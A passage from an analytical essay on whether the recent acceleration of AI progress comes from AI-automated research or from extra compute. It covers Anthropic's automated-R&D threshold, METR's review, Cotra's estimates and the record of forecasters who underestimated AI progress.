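The threshold is met if the extra growth comes from better algorithms that automated research produced, but not if it comes from buying chips. The models might be equally capable in both cases. But automated research can accelerate itself, since better models speed up the work that produces the next ones, whereas a company cannot keep multiplying its chip purchases by 27 for long.

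The cause also affects the baseline. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace observed without significant AI help, and also with the pace the company would expect. If the expected pace also assumes no AI help, METR's central figures fall short of a doubling. The current pace is 2 times the old one, and if AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. The current pace is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times the expected one. The figures are much too uncertain to rule out a doubling, and Cotra, who compares only with the earlier pace, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

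Anthropic's own statements have changed quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2 in the public version of its August risk report, but considered a higher factor plausible in the private version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

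On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

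Crossing the threshold can trigger two duties. If a risk report covers models that cross it and leaves out important information, the policy requires at least one outside reviewer to see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, Anthropic must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A wrong attribution could cause these duties to start too late, or slow the company down in response to a speed-up that was about to end anyway.

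### What the cause implies for next year

Before the acceleration, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year. If a one-off improvement caused the acceleration, the index should rise by about 15.5 points again next year, from a higher starting level. If the cause continues at its present strength, the rise should be about 29 points. If AI is speeding up research and improving as a result, the rise could be even larger.

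In this last case, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up and in AI's share of it, Cotra puts the required increase in labour at 4- to 9-fold. The increase may need to be about 10-fold by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A simple extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

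Most of that forecast depends on the attribution. If extra research compute supplied half of the speed-up, the speed-up required a smaller gain in labour, and future progress depends more on how fast Anthropic can obtain chips. Diminishing returns could also slow the loop, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows the same dependence. Its author writes in the full title that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the claim were true. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

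### When explaining a gain away misleads

Most of the errors described so far would make a forecaster expect too much progress, but recent forecasts have more often expected too little. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

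These results don't show why the forecasts were too low. Some forecasters may have dismissed earlier gains as leakage or narrow practice, but others may have distrusted steep trends or expected a shortage of chips. The errors are also not independent, because a single unexpected advance could have made many of the forecasts wrong at once. The scores do show that scepticism was not a safe default over this period. "The model had probably seen the questions" is a causal claim, and it implies that the model will fail on new ones. It is a poor reason to lower a forecast if nobody has tested whether the model does fail on them.

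A correct explanation can mislead too, if people treat it as a reason to ignore a trend. In an earlier essay, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic was growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. A forecaster who correctly attributed the acceleration to this shift would still have been wrong to expect growth to fall back. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies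 had passed that by July, at $100 billion.

### When the cause does not matter

A good objection to this is that safety depends on what a system can do, regardless of where the ability came from. If a model can build working exploits, they do the same harm whether or not it learned from a teacher model. A company deciding whether to release the model should measure the ability with the best available elicitation and act on the result. Waiting for an explanation would only delay the decision.

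Under Anthropic's policy, what produced a capability doesn't matter for some thresholds. Those for chemical and biological weapons depend on how much help a model can give. The same applies to one of the ways to meet the threshold for automated research, which is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

The objection is weaker when the evidence is a benchmark score, because what we can infer from the score depends on its cause. A model that has memorised a leaked exploit can still attack any computer with that flaw, but its score is weak evidence that it can exploit flaws it has never seen. Testers can check this with new tasks, but they cannot test everything, and any conclusion about untested tasks depends on why they think the model did well on the tested ones.

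To estimate how soon others will match what one system can do, a government also needs to know where the ability came from. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, only a few companies could reproduce it soon. If it came from a better scaffold, anyone with an older model of similar quality might have it within days of the scaffold's release.
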